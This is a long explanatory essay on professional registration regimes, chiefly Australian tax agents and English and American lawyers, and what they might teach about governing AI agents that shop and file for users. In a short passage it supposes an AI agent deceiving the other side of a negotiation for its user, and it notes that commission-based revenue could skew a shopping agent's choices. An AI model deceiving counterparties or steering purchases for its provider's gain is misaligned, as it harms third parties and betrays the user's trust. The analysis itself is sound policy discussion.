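# What professional registration regimes could teach about governing AI agents acting for clients

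## What is a register of agents, and what problem does it solve?

A register of agents is an official list of the people and firms who may act for clients in a field such as tax, law or securities broking. The body that keeps the list sets conditions for joining and staying on it, and removes those who break them. Many countries run such registers for human professionals. Software built on AI models has begun to shop, fill in forms and negotiate for its users, and lawyers and regulators are asking which of these rules should also apply to it.

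### A client who cannot check the work

The owner of a small café pays a tax agent to prepare her return. She gives him her invoices, signs where he points, and receives a refund weeks later. She doesn't know whether another agent would have got her a larger refund, or whether hers depends on a deduction that the tax office will reject in three years. If it does, she will have to pay. Economists call her the principal, the person for whom someone acts and who bears the consequences. The principal-agent problem arises because the tax agent knows more than she does and may want different things.

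Lawyers also use the words "agent" and "principal". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, as a relationship of trust in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. That control is hard to exercise when the principal lacks the agent's expertise. The café owner hired a tax agent because she does not know tax law, and for the same reason she cannot supervise him.

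Before a client hires a tax agent, she cannot see how skilled or honest he is, a problem economists call hidden information. Once he starts work, she cannot see whether he read the invoices, or whether he recommends a pension product because its seller pays him a commission. Economists call this hidden action, and a test of his competence on the day he set up in business does little about it.

Buyers can judge most purchases better with time. The buyer of a used car learns within months what she has bought, but the café owner may never learn how good the tax agent's work was. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added such services to economists' classification of goods as "credence goods". Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert can exploit a client's ignorance: doing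 too little (undertreatment), doing more than the client needs (overtreatment), and billing for more work than was done (overcharging). A tax agent might miss a deduction, set up a family trust for someone with one shop, or bill six hours for forty minutes' work.

The evidence they cite suggests that clients are right to worry. In a Swiss study, ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors or their relatives were. A US Department of Transportation survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Neither figure concerns tax, and both reached the economics literature in the 1990s, but they suggest that people would buy less of a service if they could judge whether they needed it.

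Competition sometimes solves this problem without a regulator. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts choose prices that remove their own incentive to cheat if three conditions hold. Customers must be similar to one another, it must be much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the treatment, and either the customer must be able to verify which service she received or the law must hold the expert liable for doing too little. Tax work fits these conditions poorly because clients' affairs differ a great deal and liability helps only clients whose agents' errors are discovered.

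### The case for a minimum standard

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of how hidden quality affects a whole market. In a simple version of its model, the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so trade would benefit both if both knew its quality.

Suppose that only owners can see quality. At a price p, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or three quarters of p. Buyers therefore refuse at any price, because lowering it also drives out the better cars that remain. No cars are sold, although every sale would have left both sides better off. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty in general includes the honest business it drives out as well as what cheated customers lose.

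A small extension of the model shows how a minimum standard can help. Suppose the state bars all cars of quality below 2/3, the worst third. At a price of 2, every remaining owner will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 4/3, which is worth exactly 2 to a buyer, so two thirds of the cars can be sold again. The argument for an entry test for tax agents is much the same. If clients cannot tell careful agents from careless ones, they will pay only for average work, and the careful agents, whose work costs more to do, will leave.

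Akerlof listed licensing among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, along with guarantees, brand names and chains. A brand gives its owner a reason to maintain quality because disappointed customers stay away. This works less well for tax returns than for hamburgers, because a client may never find out that her return was done badly. The case for licensing is therefore stronger for tax preparation than for the used-car market that made the theory famous.

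The case for a register is still conditional. Hayne Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), showed that quality generally declines in markets where buyers know less about it than sellers do, and that minimum standards raise welfare in some of these markets, though they are not generally the best remedy. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable and concluded that a lemons problem is not enough by itself to justify one. When he changed the assumption about what suppliers give up by entering the trade, Leland's more general conclusions in favour of licensing no longer held. This kind of theory can help identify when a register might help, but measurement is needed to find out whether a given register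 does.

### Registration, certification and licensing

Economists who distrust licensing usually start from *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962), which separates three levels of control. Under registration, anyone who carries on an activity must enter their name on a list, and nobody can turn them away. Friedman's example is the taxi driver, whose number in the cab lets a passenger report a theft. Under certification, the state vouches for a person's skill but leaves everyone else free to practise. In most American states at the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, anyone who does the work without a licence faces a fine or prison.

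Certification thus protects a title, while licensing protects an activity. Only licensing requires the law to define where the activity begins and ends, a boundary lawyers call the perimeter. The distinction can blur. For example, Friedman noted that many states were reserving more and more kinds of work for certified accountants. Statutes also do not follow his vocabulary. If a register can refuse applicants and expel members, and outsiders may not do the work, it is licensing in Friedman's sense even when the law calls it registration.

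Friedman objected that all three levels almost inevitably become tools a trade uses to gain a monopoly at the public's expense. The members of an occupation care intensely about its entry rules, while each customer spends too little on it to bother. Members therefore press to turn registration into certification, and certification into licensing. After that, the people the rules keep out find other work and lose interest in changing them. He pointed to American medicine, where the American Medical Association's council approved the medical schools and state laws admitted only graduates of approved schools. During the 1930s the council wrote to tell the schools they were taking more students than they could properly train, and within two years every school had cut its intake.

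He thought certification would satisfy nearly everyone who defends licensing on the ground that clients are ignorant. The café owner would be told which agents had passed the test and could decide whether to pay more for one of them. If certified agents restricted their numbers and raised their fees, she could hire an uncertified one, and that possibility would keep them in check.

This argument is good where only the client's interests are at stake. It is much weaker where the harm falls on others, as Friedman himself accepted with the example of an incompetent physician who starts an epidemic. A tax agent who invents deductions for two hundred clients harms other taxpayers, but the clients may be delighted with him, and no label will put them off. Similarly, a user may well gain when their AI agent deceives the other side in a negotiation. Harm to third parties is therefore a stronger reason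 to control an activity than clients' ignorance is, but a regulator who relies on it must still keep the trade from writing its own entry rules.

### The five working parts

To do more than collect names, a register needs an entry test, a code of conduct, monitoring, sanctions and a public record. The entry test addresses hidden information by having someone with the expertise the client lacks check applicants' competence, honesty and often finances before they take on any work. The code of conduct sets out duties that a client would not know to ask for in a contract, such as disclosing commissions.

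Monitoring addresses hidden action, and for credence goods it is the hardest part of a register to get right. Complaints take the least effort to collect, but clients who cannot recognise bad work do not complain about it. A regulator that waits for complaints will mostly hear about late replies and high bills, so it has to inspect some of the work itself. Sanctions enforce the code. They range from warnings, through scope restrictions that limit the kinds of work an agent may take on, to deregistration, which ends the right to act. The public record lets clients look up an agent before hiring one, and makes it harder for someone who has lost their registration to start again under a new name.

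Each part depends on the others. Without monitoring, for instance, an entry test shows only what an agent was like on the day he took it.

### What an AI agent is

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) defines AI agents as increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly affect the world outside them. A service that only looks up information does not qualify. An agent plans and acts in a loop, often using other software, until it has finished a multi-step task.

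Suppose a user asks Muse, Meta's personal agent, for a television under $400 that suits a games console. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. A chatbot would reply with suggestions, but Muse can therefore compare models on several shops' sites, put one in the cart, enter the delivery address and card details, and check out.

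Several parties are involved in that order. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, distinguishes the agent, Muse, from Muse Spark, the model that powers it. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that offers the agent to the public is the agent provider. Meta is both, but a tax-software firm that rented a model from another company and sold a filing agent built on it would be only a provider. The user, such as the café owner, is the principal. The instance is the single running copy of the agent that works for this user on this task. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser. These categories leave out a second agent that Schenck describes, Sentinel, which checks that Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved.

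A human tax agent has the skill, makes the decision and can be punished for it. With an AI agent, these three things are separated. A bad purchase might result from the model, the tools and instructions the provider added, a vague request, or something one instance read on a web page, so it is far from obvious whose name a register should list.

The principal-agent problem still applies to AI agents. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks which methods the user has authorised, when the agent should come back for consent, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. The agent's loyalty is also in doubt. Muse is free to use, and Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that Meta hopes to cover Muse's running costs with fees on the purchases it makes for users. A human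 broker paid this way would have an obvious conflict of interest. The user can see whether the television works with the console, but she cannot easily tell whether a better one would have earned Meta less, and to that extent even a shopping agent sells a credence good. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software that acts very quickly, operates at large scale and makes decisions people cannot interpret.

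For consumers in late 2026, AI agents mostly shop, book travel and handle email and schedules. They are far from reliable at shopping. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, partly because many agents failed to ask relevant questions, such as whether the television had to work with games. Wahba also reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23 per cent trust it to handle the transaction. Some wary shops block the agents, including Amazon, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

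The sums agents spend are small but growing fast. Landymore reports that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same days a year earlier, it had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, puts agents' orders in that week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Muse, Grok and ChatGPT placed 90 per cent of the agent orders on that network in the week to 29 November, so a register of shopping-agent providers could begin with only a few entries.

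## How does a tax agent join, keep and lose registration?

In Australia, the café owner's tax agent would need permission from a national regulator, the Tax Practitioners Board, to charge her for preparing a return. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2025–26*, registered agents lodged 61 per cent of individual income tax returns for 2023–24 and 95 per cent of all other income tax returns. This is licensing in Friedman's sense, although the governing statute, the *Tax Agent Services Act 2009*, uses the word "registration".

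### Getting onto the register

To register under section 20-5 of the Act, an individual must be at least 18, a fit and proper person, and able to maintain professional indemnity insurance. They must also have the qualifications and experience that the regulations prescribe. One route requires an accounting degree, approved courses in tax and commercial law, and a year of relevant work. Other routes require voting membership of a professional association that the Board recognises.

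Under section 20-15, the Board decides whether someone is fit and proper by considering whether the person is "of good fame, integrity and character". It must also check the previous five years for certain events, including a conviction for a serious tax offence or for dishonesty, a penalty for promoting a tax exploitation scheme, bankruptcy, and time in prison. None of these leads to automatic refusal. The Board's *Fit and proper person* (2010), an explanatory paper last updated in 2024, explains that the Board weighs the circumstances and does not apply a formula. The test covers honesty and solvency but not skill, which falls under the qualification requirements. The Act does not require anyone to look at a return the applicant has prepared.

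The Board must register an applicant who meets the conditions. If it doesn't decide a first application within four months, the application counts as refused. In 2025–26 it processed 98 per cent of new and renewal applications within 30 days. It can also limit a new agent to particular subject areas, so a scope restriction is not always a punishment.

Insurance is meant to cover the mistakes that an entry test cannot prevent. The Act makes it a condition of entry and renewal, and a continuing duty under the code of conduct. Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the agent did the work. This suits tax, where an error may surface years after the refund, but it also means that an agent who lets cover lapse exposes past clients as well as current ones. Policies commonly exclude the policyholder's own fraud, so a client cheated by an agent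 may find that no insurer will pay.

Companies can register too. Every director must be fit and proper, even those who are not registered agents. The company must also have enough registered individuals to provide a competent service and supervise the work. The Act sets no ratio of supervisors to staff or to returns.

Compliance with this supervision rule is easy to fake. The Tax Practitioners Board's *Protecting public trust* (2025) describes a Queensland company, Can Do Accounting Services, that lodged more than 3,000 returns over four years without proper oversight. The man who ran it had never been a registered tax agent. He had listed supervising agents who had not agreed to the role or taken part in the work, and a phone call to any of them would probably have exposed him. The Board ended the company's registration and barred it from reapplying for two years. The 2025–26 annual report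 describes a larger case, in which a network of agents and companies invented jobs and supervisors and diverted clients' refunds into other people's accounts. The Board uncovered the scheme by investigating the members together, then terminated four registrations and imposed five-year bans.

### Staying on it

Registration lasts for a fixed period of at least a year, and the Board is moving agents to annual renewal. To renew, agents must still be fit and proper, hold insurance, and have completed the continuing professional education the Board requires. They apply between 30 and 90 days before their registration expires, and stay registered until the Board decides.

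Much of the registration process depends on what agents disclose about themselves. The Tax Practitioners Board (2026) reported that a court had convicted and fined a former agent over a renewal form he lodged in October 2024. The form asked whether he, or any entity he controlled, was behind on tax obligations, and he answered "No". He pleaded guilty to making a false or misleading statement.

Between renewals, an agent must tell the Board within 30 days if he no longer meets a condition of registration, or if he has reasonable grounds to believe he has committed a significant breach of the code. He must also report significant breaches by other agents. This duty is awkward in a small profession, but an agent who takes over the café's file can recognise bad work that the owner would miss.

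### What the code requires

The code of conduct, in section 30-10, has 17 items under five headings. The honesty and integrity items require the agent to act honestly, obey the tax laws in his own affairs, and account for any money he holds on trust for a client. Under independence, he must manage conflicts of interest and act "lawfully in the best interests" of the client. The word "lawfully" limits this duty, since a client's interest in paying less tax does not justify a false return. Under confidentiality, he must not disclose the client's affairs without permission unless the law requires it.

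The competence items also cover work that others do on the agent's behalf. He must keep his knowledge up to date and take reasonable care to establish the client's circumstances and apply the law to them correctly. If the café owner says that her new car is a delivery van, he may have to ask questions before he puts it in the return.

The last heading covers "other responsibilities". Several concern the tax system more than the client, and a client cannot release the agent from these. The agent must not knowingly obstruct the administration of the tax laws, and must respond to the Board's requests in good time. He may not have people disqualified under the Act do tax work for him without the Board's approval. He must also explain to clients their rights and obligations.

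Some duties protect people who have never met the agent. Umesh (2026), in *TPB cancels Xact Taxation registration over compliance breaches*, reported that a firm formerly called Tax Refund on Spot had lost its registration over failures in identity checks and record-keeping. Without an identity check, an agent may help someone claim a refund in a stranger's name.

The responsible minister can add obligations without a new Act, provided they are consistent with the existing code. The Tax Practitioners Board's *Improving integrity in the tax profession* (2024) describes one such expansion, which took effect for most agents in July 2025 and included duties about false statements and keeping clients informed. This is a quick way to update the code, but it also gives a politician some control over the terms on which about 64,000 people and firms do business.

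### From a caution to a ten-year ban

When an investigation shows a breach of the code, the Board can give a written caution, make an order, suspend the agent, terminate his registration, or combine these. Orders suit an agent who is careless but honest. An order can require him to take a course, work under a named supervisor, provide only certain services, or write to all his current clients about what the Board found.

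A terminated agent could otherwise reapply immediately, so the Tax Practitioners Board can also set a period during which he may not apply. Under the Board's guidance of November 2026, the maximum remains five years for conduct before 1 October 2026 but is ten years for conduct that began or continued after that date. Long bans are for dishonesty, persistent breaches, serious incompetence or a risk of repetition. The shortest are for isolated lapses by agents who cooperated and whose mistakes did not risk loss to clients or harm to the profession's integrity.

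The longer ban came with a wider reform, which the Australian Treasury (2026) presented partly as a response to the PwC scandal. A partner at the accounting firm had shared confidential government plans for tax law. The Board can now issue infringement notices and accept legally enforceable undertakings. In serious, high-risk cases, it can also suspend an agent for up to 90 days without first completing, or even starting, an investigation.

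The accounting body CPA Australia argued that the regulations accompanying the interim suspension power did not reflect the high threshold that Parliament intended (Brownlee, 2026, *TPB's interim suspension powers could lead to devastating consequences*). The concern is reasonable, because a small practice that cannot work for three months at the height of the tax season may not survive, even if the Board later clears it. But a termination takes effect at least 28 days after the notice, so without an interim power, an agent who was diverting refunds could keep working throughout the investigation and the notice period.

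A ban also achieves little if the agent can go on working unregistered. *Laws to expand TPB powers pass parliament* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports that the new law creates five criminal offences for unregistered people who sell tax services, advertise them or pose as agents. The maximum penalty is 40 months in prison, a fine of 200 penalty units (the standard unit for fines in Australian law), or both. The top civil penalty rose from 250 to 2,500 units for individuals and from 1,250 to 50,000 for companies. Accountants Daily's *Why a looming $18m penalty cap has the profession on edge* gives the new maximums as A$910,000 for a sole trader and over A$18 million for a company. Registered agents who breach the code can now face civil penalties too.

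### Two agents who lost their registration

The Tax Practitioners Board's *Tax Agent* (2023) describes an unnamed agent who received what was then the maximum ban. In August 2023 the Board Conduct Committee, which decides misconduct cases, found that the agent had breached five items of the code. The agent had lied to the Board and falsified an invoice for work done for a client. Returns were overdue for several clients, the agent and related entities. The agent also lacked adequate insurance and had ignored many requests from the Board.

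Clients could see some of the agent's failures themselves, such as unanswered enquiries. Others were harder to detect, such as the agent not telling one client that the tax office was auditing them. The committee said it imposed the full five years because the conduct was serious and systematic.

In the second case, reported by Wilson (2025) in *'Surrender rejected'*, an agent asked to surrender registration after the Board had served notice of an investigation. The Act normally requires the Board to accept a surrender, but not where an investigation would make that inappropriate. The committee refused, completed the investigation, found that the agent was not a fit and proper person and imposed a two-year ban. The refusal mattered because a ban can only follow a termination for cause. An agent who could resign as soon as the notice arrived might avoid a finding and apply again later.

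This agent had made six false statements in renewal applications by failing to declare a current or recent bankruptcy. Bankruptcies are on the public record in Australia, so a routine check of the insolvency index could have caught the lie. The agent had also left tax debts unpaid and lodged activity statements for four clients that led to total shortfalls of more than A$1.2 million. The tax office later cancelled those clients' registrations for goods and services tax because they were not carrying on a business. Most of the potential loss was to public revenue, and the clients had little reason to report the agent.

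### How often the Board acts

At 30 June 2026, the Tax Practitioners Board had 63,911 practitioners on its register. Of these, 47,064 were tax agents and 16,847 were BAS agents, who do a narrower range of work centred on the activity statements that businesses file. During the year the Board imposed 162 sanctions after investigations, including 66 written cautions and 67 terminations, or about one termination for every 950 registrants.

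The Board received 1,555 complaints, 12,318 referrals from the tax office's tip-off centre and 1,077 leads from the tax office and other agencies. It rated 742 complaints and referrals as high risk. About two thirds of those were referrals, so a regulator that relied on complaints alone would have missed most of the high-risk cases. But about one in six complaints earned a high-risk rating, against roughly one in 25 referrals. Clients and others who do complain therefore seem to be a better source than the theory of credence goods might suggest.

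In 2017–18, the Tax Practitioners Board imposed 287 sanctions: 182 cautions, 81 orders and 24 terminations. The total has since fallen by more than 40 per cent, while terminations have nearly tripled. The two years are not fully comparable, because in 2017–18 the Board also regulated financial advisers who gave tax advice. The counts also don't show whether terminations rose because conduct worsened or because the Board decided to pursue harder cases.

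It is unclear whether any of this deters misconduct. In the Board's 2026 survey, 52 per cent of practitioners agreed that its disciplinary action did so, against a target of 73 per cent, and 30 per cent were unsure. Just over 7 per cent of the 7,942 people surveyed replied, and their opinions would be weak evidence about deterrence even if more people had replied.

Agents can challenge the Board before the Administrative Review Tribunal, and some win a lighter sanction. Of seven final decisions the tribunal published during the year, two upheld refusals to register, two shortened bans and three substituted a lesser sanction. The Board appealed against those three. The tribunal refused 14 applications to put the Board's decisions on hold, so an agent who eventually wins may still have lost months of work.

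Removing an agent affects many clients. The Board contacted more than 32,000 clients of about 60 terminated practitioners, an average of over 500 each. The Board's total spending for the year was A$33 million, or about A$516 per registrant, and application fees covered less than a third of it.

### Britain and the United States ask for less

The United Kingdom had no compulsory register of tax advisers until 2026. Under a policy paper from HMRC, the tax authority, advisers who deal with HMRC for clients would have to register and meet minimum standards from 1 April 2026. The start appears to have slipped to May 2026, the date given by FigsFlow, a software vendor.

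The British conditions cover advisers' conduct and their own tax affairs but include no test of competence. In *Finance (No.2) Bill 2025-26 clauses 220-246 and schedules 19 & 20* (2026), the accountancy body ICAEW objected that a firm would automatically fail the conditions if HMRC imposed certain anti-avoidance penalties on it, even if it paid them. ICAEW wanted the firm to lose its registration only if it failed to pay them. The bill would also let HMRC suspend an adviser for up to 12 months if the adviser's behaviour in dealings with HMRC fell below the standard reasonably expected. The adviser would have to tell clients about any suspension longer than 30 days. According to Tax Adviser's *Agent Standards*, a whole firm could be suspended if one key individual failed to comply with tax rules, although the revised bill added a notice period.

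This arrangement gives HMRC considerable power over advisers, who need its permission to keep working even though their job includes arguing with it for clients. Australia partly separates registration from tax collection. The Board has statutory independence and reports to a minister, although its staff come from the tax office.

In Britain, the duty to register also depends on contact with HMRC, so someone who designs an avoidance scheme and leaves the filing to others may not need to join. Separate powers cover some of this gap. Tax Adviser's *Sanctionable conduct* (2026) explains that, since April 2026, HMRC has been able to pursue a wider range of advisers who intentionally facilitate tax losses, with higher penalties and mandatory public naming.

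The United States tried something closer to the Australian model. Under Treasury rules known as Circular 230, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supervises the lawyers, certified public accountants and "enrolled agents" who represent taxpayers before it. Many paid tax preparers belong to none of these groups. In 2011 the IRS extended the rules to them, requiring them to pass a competence exam, pay an annual fee and complete 15 hours of continuing education a year. Three independent preparers sued, and in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) a federal appeals court struck the scheme down.

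The IRS had relied on a statute, first enacted in 1884, that lets the Treasury regulate people who represent others before it. The court held that preparers assist taxpayers but do not represent them, because they have no legal authority to act in a taxpayer's place. It also reasoned that preparing a return is not "practice" before the department, a word that suggests something more like arguing a case. Congress had passed several narrower laws aimed at preparers, which would have been largely unnecessary if the old statute already applied to those people. The court concluded that Congress had not authorised the IRS to test preparers, and did not decide whether testing was a good idea.

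Paid preparers in America must still obtain an identification number and put it on the returns they prepare. The number is very close to Friedman's taxi number. It helps the IRS trace a run of bad returns to one person, but a client can't use it to judge whether that person understands tax.

### When tax software counts as an agent

Australian law defines a tax agent service as one that helps a taxpayer work out her tax liabilities or entitlements, advises her about them, or represents her to the tax office, in circumstances where she can reasonably be expected to rely on it. The supplier needs registration only if it receives a fee or other reward.

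If the café owner types in her figures and a program adds them up, she still makes the judgements, and the supplier seems only to provide a tool. If she instead uploads her invoices and a paid service decides which costs are deductible and completes the return, the definition does not seem to exempt the supplier from registration just because software did the work. To register as a company, the supplier would need enough registered humans to supervise the service.

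More often a registered agent uses the software himself. He then answers for the result, because the code requires competence and reasonable care whatever tools he uses. Australian law also penalises an agent who signs a declaration about a document that someone else prepared, unless the preparer was another registered individual or an individual supervised by one. If the agent runs a program on his own computer, he has presumably prepared the return himself, because the program is not a legal entity. If an outside company's service produces the whole return, the company has arguably prepared it, and neither exception covers a company.

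American law draws a similar line. Someone who provides only typing, copying or "other mechanical assistance" is not a tax return preparer. In the 1980s the IRS ruled that a firm running a computerised return service could be a preparer if its program made substantive decisions about tax. This has given little protection to people who prepare their own returns with software. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), for example, the US Tax Court upheld penalties against taxpayers who blamed TurboTax for their errors.

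The British test is whether someone deals with HMRC on a client's behalf. That would seem to exclude software the café owner uses to file her own return. It is less clear whether the test excludes a service that logs in and files for her.

In Australia, a taxpayer's protections depend on whether her supplier is classed as a registered agent or a toolmaker. A registered agent must act in her best interests and carry insurance, and she can complain to the Board. With a toolmaker, she has her contract and consumer law, and she remains responsible for the return.

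## What do lawyers' regulators demand beyond competence?

An Australian tax agent must serve the client's interests within the law. A lawyer who goes to court also has duties to the judge, which can require her to act against her client. Lawyers learn clients' secrets and often hold their money, so regulators test for honesty as well as legal knowledge, and treat dishonesty more severely than almost any other failing.

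### The character test

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) admits new solicitors only if it is satisfied about their character. Applicants must send a criminal records certificate less than three months old and disclose anything relevant from anywhere in the world, including convictions, cheating in exams, financial trouble and findings by other regulators. Applicants are responsible for supplying the evidence, and the SRA takes any omission into account. The duty to disclose continues after admission.

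Even minor dishonesty in the past counts heavily against an applicant. A police caution, which is a formal warning to someone who admits an offence, is likely to lead to refusal if the offence involved dishonesty. But the SRA also considers evidence of rehabilitation, such as references from people who know what the applicant did. If conditions on the applicant's work would deal with the risk, the SRA must impose them instead of refusing.

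In the United States, each state runs its own inquiry into applicants' character. The Nebraska Supreme Court looks for a record that "justifies the trust of clients, adversaries, courts, and others", and requires applicants to complete their forms under oath. The Pennsylvania Board of Law Examiners inquires further if an applicant has made false statements, left out relevant facts or failed to repay student loans. Many states use a 36-page form with 45 questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, according to Levin's *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)* (2023). The Conference also asks employers to comment on the applicant's character (The Bar Examiner, *NCBE’s Character and Fitness Investigation Services*). If something in the file causes concern, the applicant may face an interview and occasionally a formal hearing.

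Very few applicants fail the character inquiry. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode found in 1985 that American states refused about 0.2 per cent of applicants on character grounds, and that 41 per cent of jurisdictions refused nobody. When Levin looked for recent figures, only seven jurisdictions had published any. The three that gave figures for refusals had turned away two people in total. The inquiry may also discourage dishonest people from applying, but nobody has counted them, or the potentially good lawyers it puts off.

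Levin and two colleagues tested in Connecticut whether the inquiry predicts misconduct. They followed lawyers admitted between 1989 and 1992 until 2009, and compared the applications of 152 whom the state had disciplined with those of 1,198 whom it had not. Unpaid credit card accounts raised the likelihood of discipline by 2.7 per cent, and being male by 2.5 per cent. A history of mental health problems raised it by 2.2 per cent, but only for the milder sanctions. The researchers tried and failed to build a model that would predict which lawyers would be disciplined.

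The study could not include undiscovered misconduct or the applicants Connecticut had refused, who might have become the worst lawyers. But the state refused only one or two people a year (Levin, 2015, *The Folly of Expecting Evil*). Even if every refusal was right, the examiners learned very little from the inquiry about the thousands they admitted.

One reason is that lawyers' conduct depends a good deal on their colleagues, clients and office pressures, which applicants have yet to encounter. Rhode complained that the inquiry comes "both too early and too late". It comes before the temptations of practice but after years of expensive study, when refusal seems cruel. England has a similar timing problem. According to the SRA's *What is character and suitability?*, aspiring solicitors need not disclose anything until they apply for admission. They can, however, ask for an early assessment.

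A character inquiry can even penalise honesty. Levin describes a Wisconsin applicant whom police had caught transporting 114 pounds of marijuana before she went to law school. In answer to a direct question at her hearing, she admitted to an earlier, unprosecuted drug deal, and the examiners used the admission as a reason to refuse her. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2021, pointing out that expecting applicants to volunteer such things would put the honest ones at a disadvantage.

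Rhode wanted states to spend less on the character inquiry and more on discipline. The Connecticut results support her, although there is still a case for briefly checking applicants for serious and recent dishonesty.

### Duties to the client and to the court

Most states base their codes for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.7 covers loyalty. Suppose the café owner and her landlord ask the same lawyer to draw up a new lease. Because their interests conflict, the lawyer may act for both only if she reasonably believes she can serve each of them well and both give informed consent, confirmed in writing. If one later sues the other over the lease, the lawyer cannot represent both, even if they want her to. The rule also applies where the lawyer's own interests might limit how well she represents a client, for instance if she owns shares in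 the landlord's company.

Under Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, a lawyer may not reveal anything relating to her work for a client without his express or implied consent, even if she learned it from someone else. The exceptions are narrow. For example, she may reveal information to prevent a reasonably certain death or serious injury, or to stop the client from using her services for a fraud that would cause someone substantial financial loss.

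Privilege covers less than confidentiality but gives stronger protection. It allows a client to withhold private communications with a lawyer about legal advice, even when a court or tax authority demands them. It generally does not protect a client who uses the lawyer to commit a crime. In *Prudential* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that this privilege does not extend to accountants who advise on tax law. A company may therefore have to hand over its accountant's advice on a tax scheme, but could keep the same advice secret if a solicitor had given it.

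Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, overrides confidentiality. A lawyer may not lie to a judge or offer evidence she knows to be false. If the other side has overlooked a binding precedent that goes directly against her client, she must point it out, although she does not usually have to volunteer damaging facts. If she discovers that her client has given false evidence on an important point, she must try to persuade him to correct it. If he refuses, she may have to tell the court herself, even if she learned of the lie in confidence.

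*Nix v. Whiteside*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1986, shows how this works. Emanuel Whiteside was tried for murder in Iowa after stabbing a man. He had told his lawyer that he believed the man was reaching for a gun but had not seen one. Shortly before the trial, he now said he had seen "something metallic", because he thought he would lose without a gun. His lawyer told him that testifying to this would be perjury, and that he would inform the judge and try to withdraw if Whiteside insisted. Whiteside gave his original account, and the jury convicted him.

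Whiteside argued that his lawyer had denied him an effective defence. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument, because the right to a lawyer does not include a right to help with perjury. Whiteside was entitled to decide whether to testify, and his lawyer had to argue self-defence as well as the truth allowed. But Whiteside could not instruct the lawyer to help him deceive the jury, even with his liberty at stake.

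English courts get less information. An advocate whose client refuses to correct a lie normally has to stop acting for them, but does not tell the judge why. But the order of priority is much the same. The SRA's principles include acting in each client's best interests, but when principles conflict, those that protect the wider public interest come first.

Lawyers also answer for work they delegate. Under Rule 5.3, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to set up systems that keep non-lawyers' conduct compatible with the lawyers' own duties, and a lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to keep that person's conduct compatible too. A lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she ordered or knowingly approved it, and a manager or supervisor is also responsible if she learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. If a paralegal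 leaks a file on his own initiative, his supervisor is not automatically in breach, but she would have to show that she had supervised him properly. The commentary on the rule extends it to outside services, such as a company that stores client files online, so it often comes up in discussions of AI.

### From a complaint to striking off

Anyone can report a solicitor to the SRA. According to *Investigations and enforcement* (2026), the SRA received 11,852 reports in the year to October 2024. Of those it dealt with that year, 56 per cent came from the public and 25 per cent from the profession. An assessment team first decides whether a report suggests a breach of the rules serious enough to investigate. The team sent 1,763 reports for investigation and closed 8,317 with no further action. Complaints about poor service mostly go to a separate ombudsman.

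Most investigations end within a year, and many find no serious breach. For less serious misconduct, the SRA can issue a warning or rebuke, put conditions on a solicitor's work, or impose a fine of up to £25,000 for solicitors in traditional firms. It makes a fair number of mistakes at this level. In 2023/24, 24 of the 57 reviews of its sanctions and conditions went entirely in the solicitor's favour.

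To strike off a solicitor who does not agree to go, the SRA has to bring a case before an independent tribunal. It does so if it has a realistic prospect of proving misconduct, expects a penalty that it cannot impose itself, and thinks a prosecution would be in the public interest. According to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a solicitor member of the Tribunal checks that there is a case to answer, and the accused then has eight weeks to respond. About 14 weeks after that check, the Tribunal holds a hearing to prepare the case.

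Some solicitors admit the allegations and agree a penalty with the SRA, which the Tribunal can accept or reject. Otherwise a panel, normally of two solicitors and one lay member, hears the evidence. It can impose an unlimited fine, suspend the solicitor or strike them off the roll, the official list of solicitors. Either side can appeal to the High Court, but its judges are reluctant to change a penalty. A judgment published by The National Archives repeats a 1956 statement that doing so would take "a very strong case".

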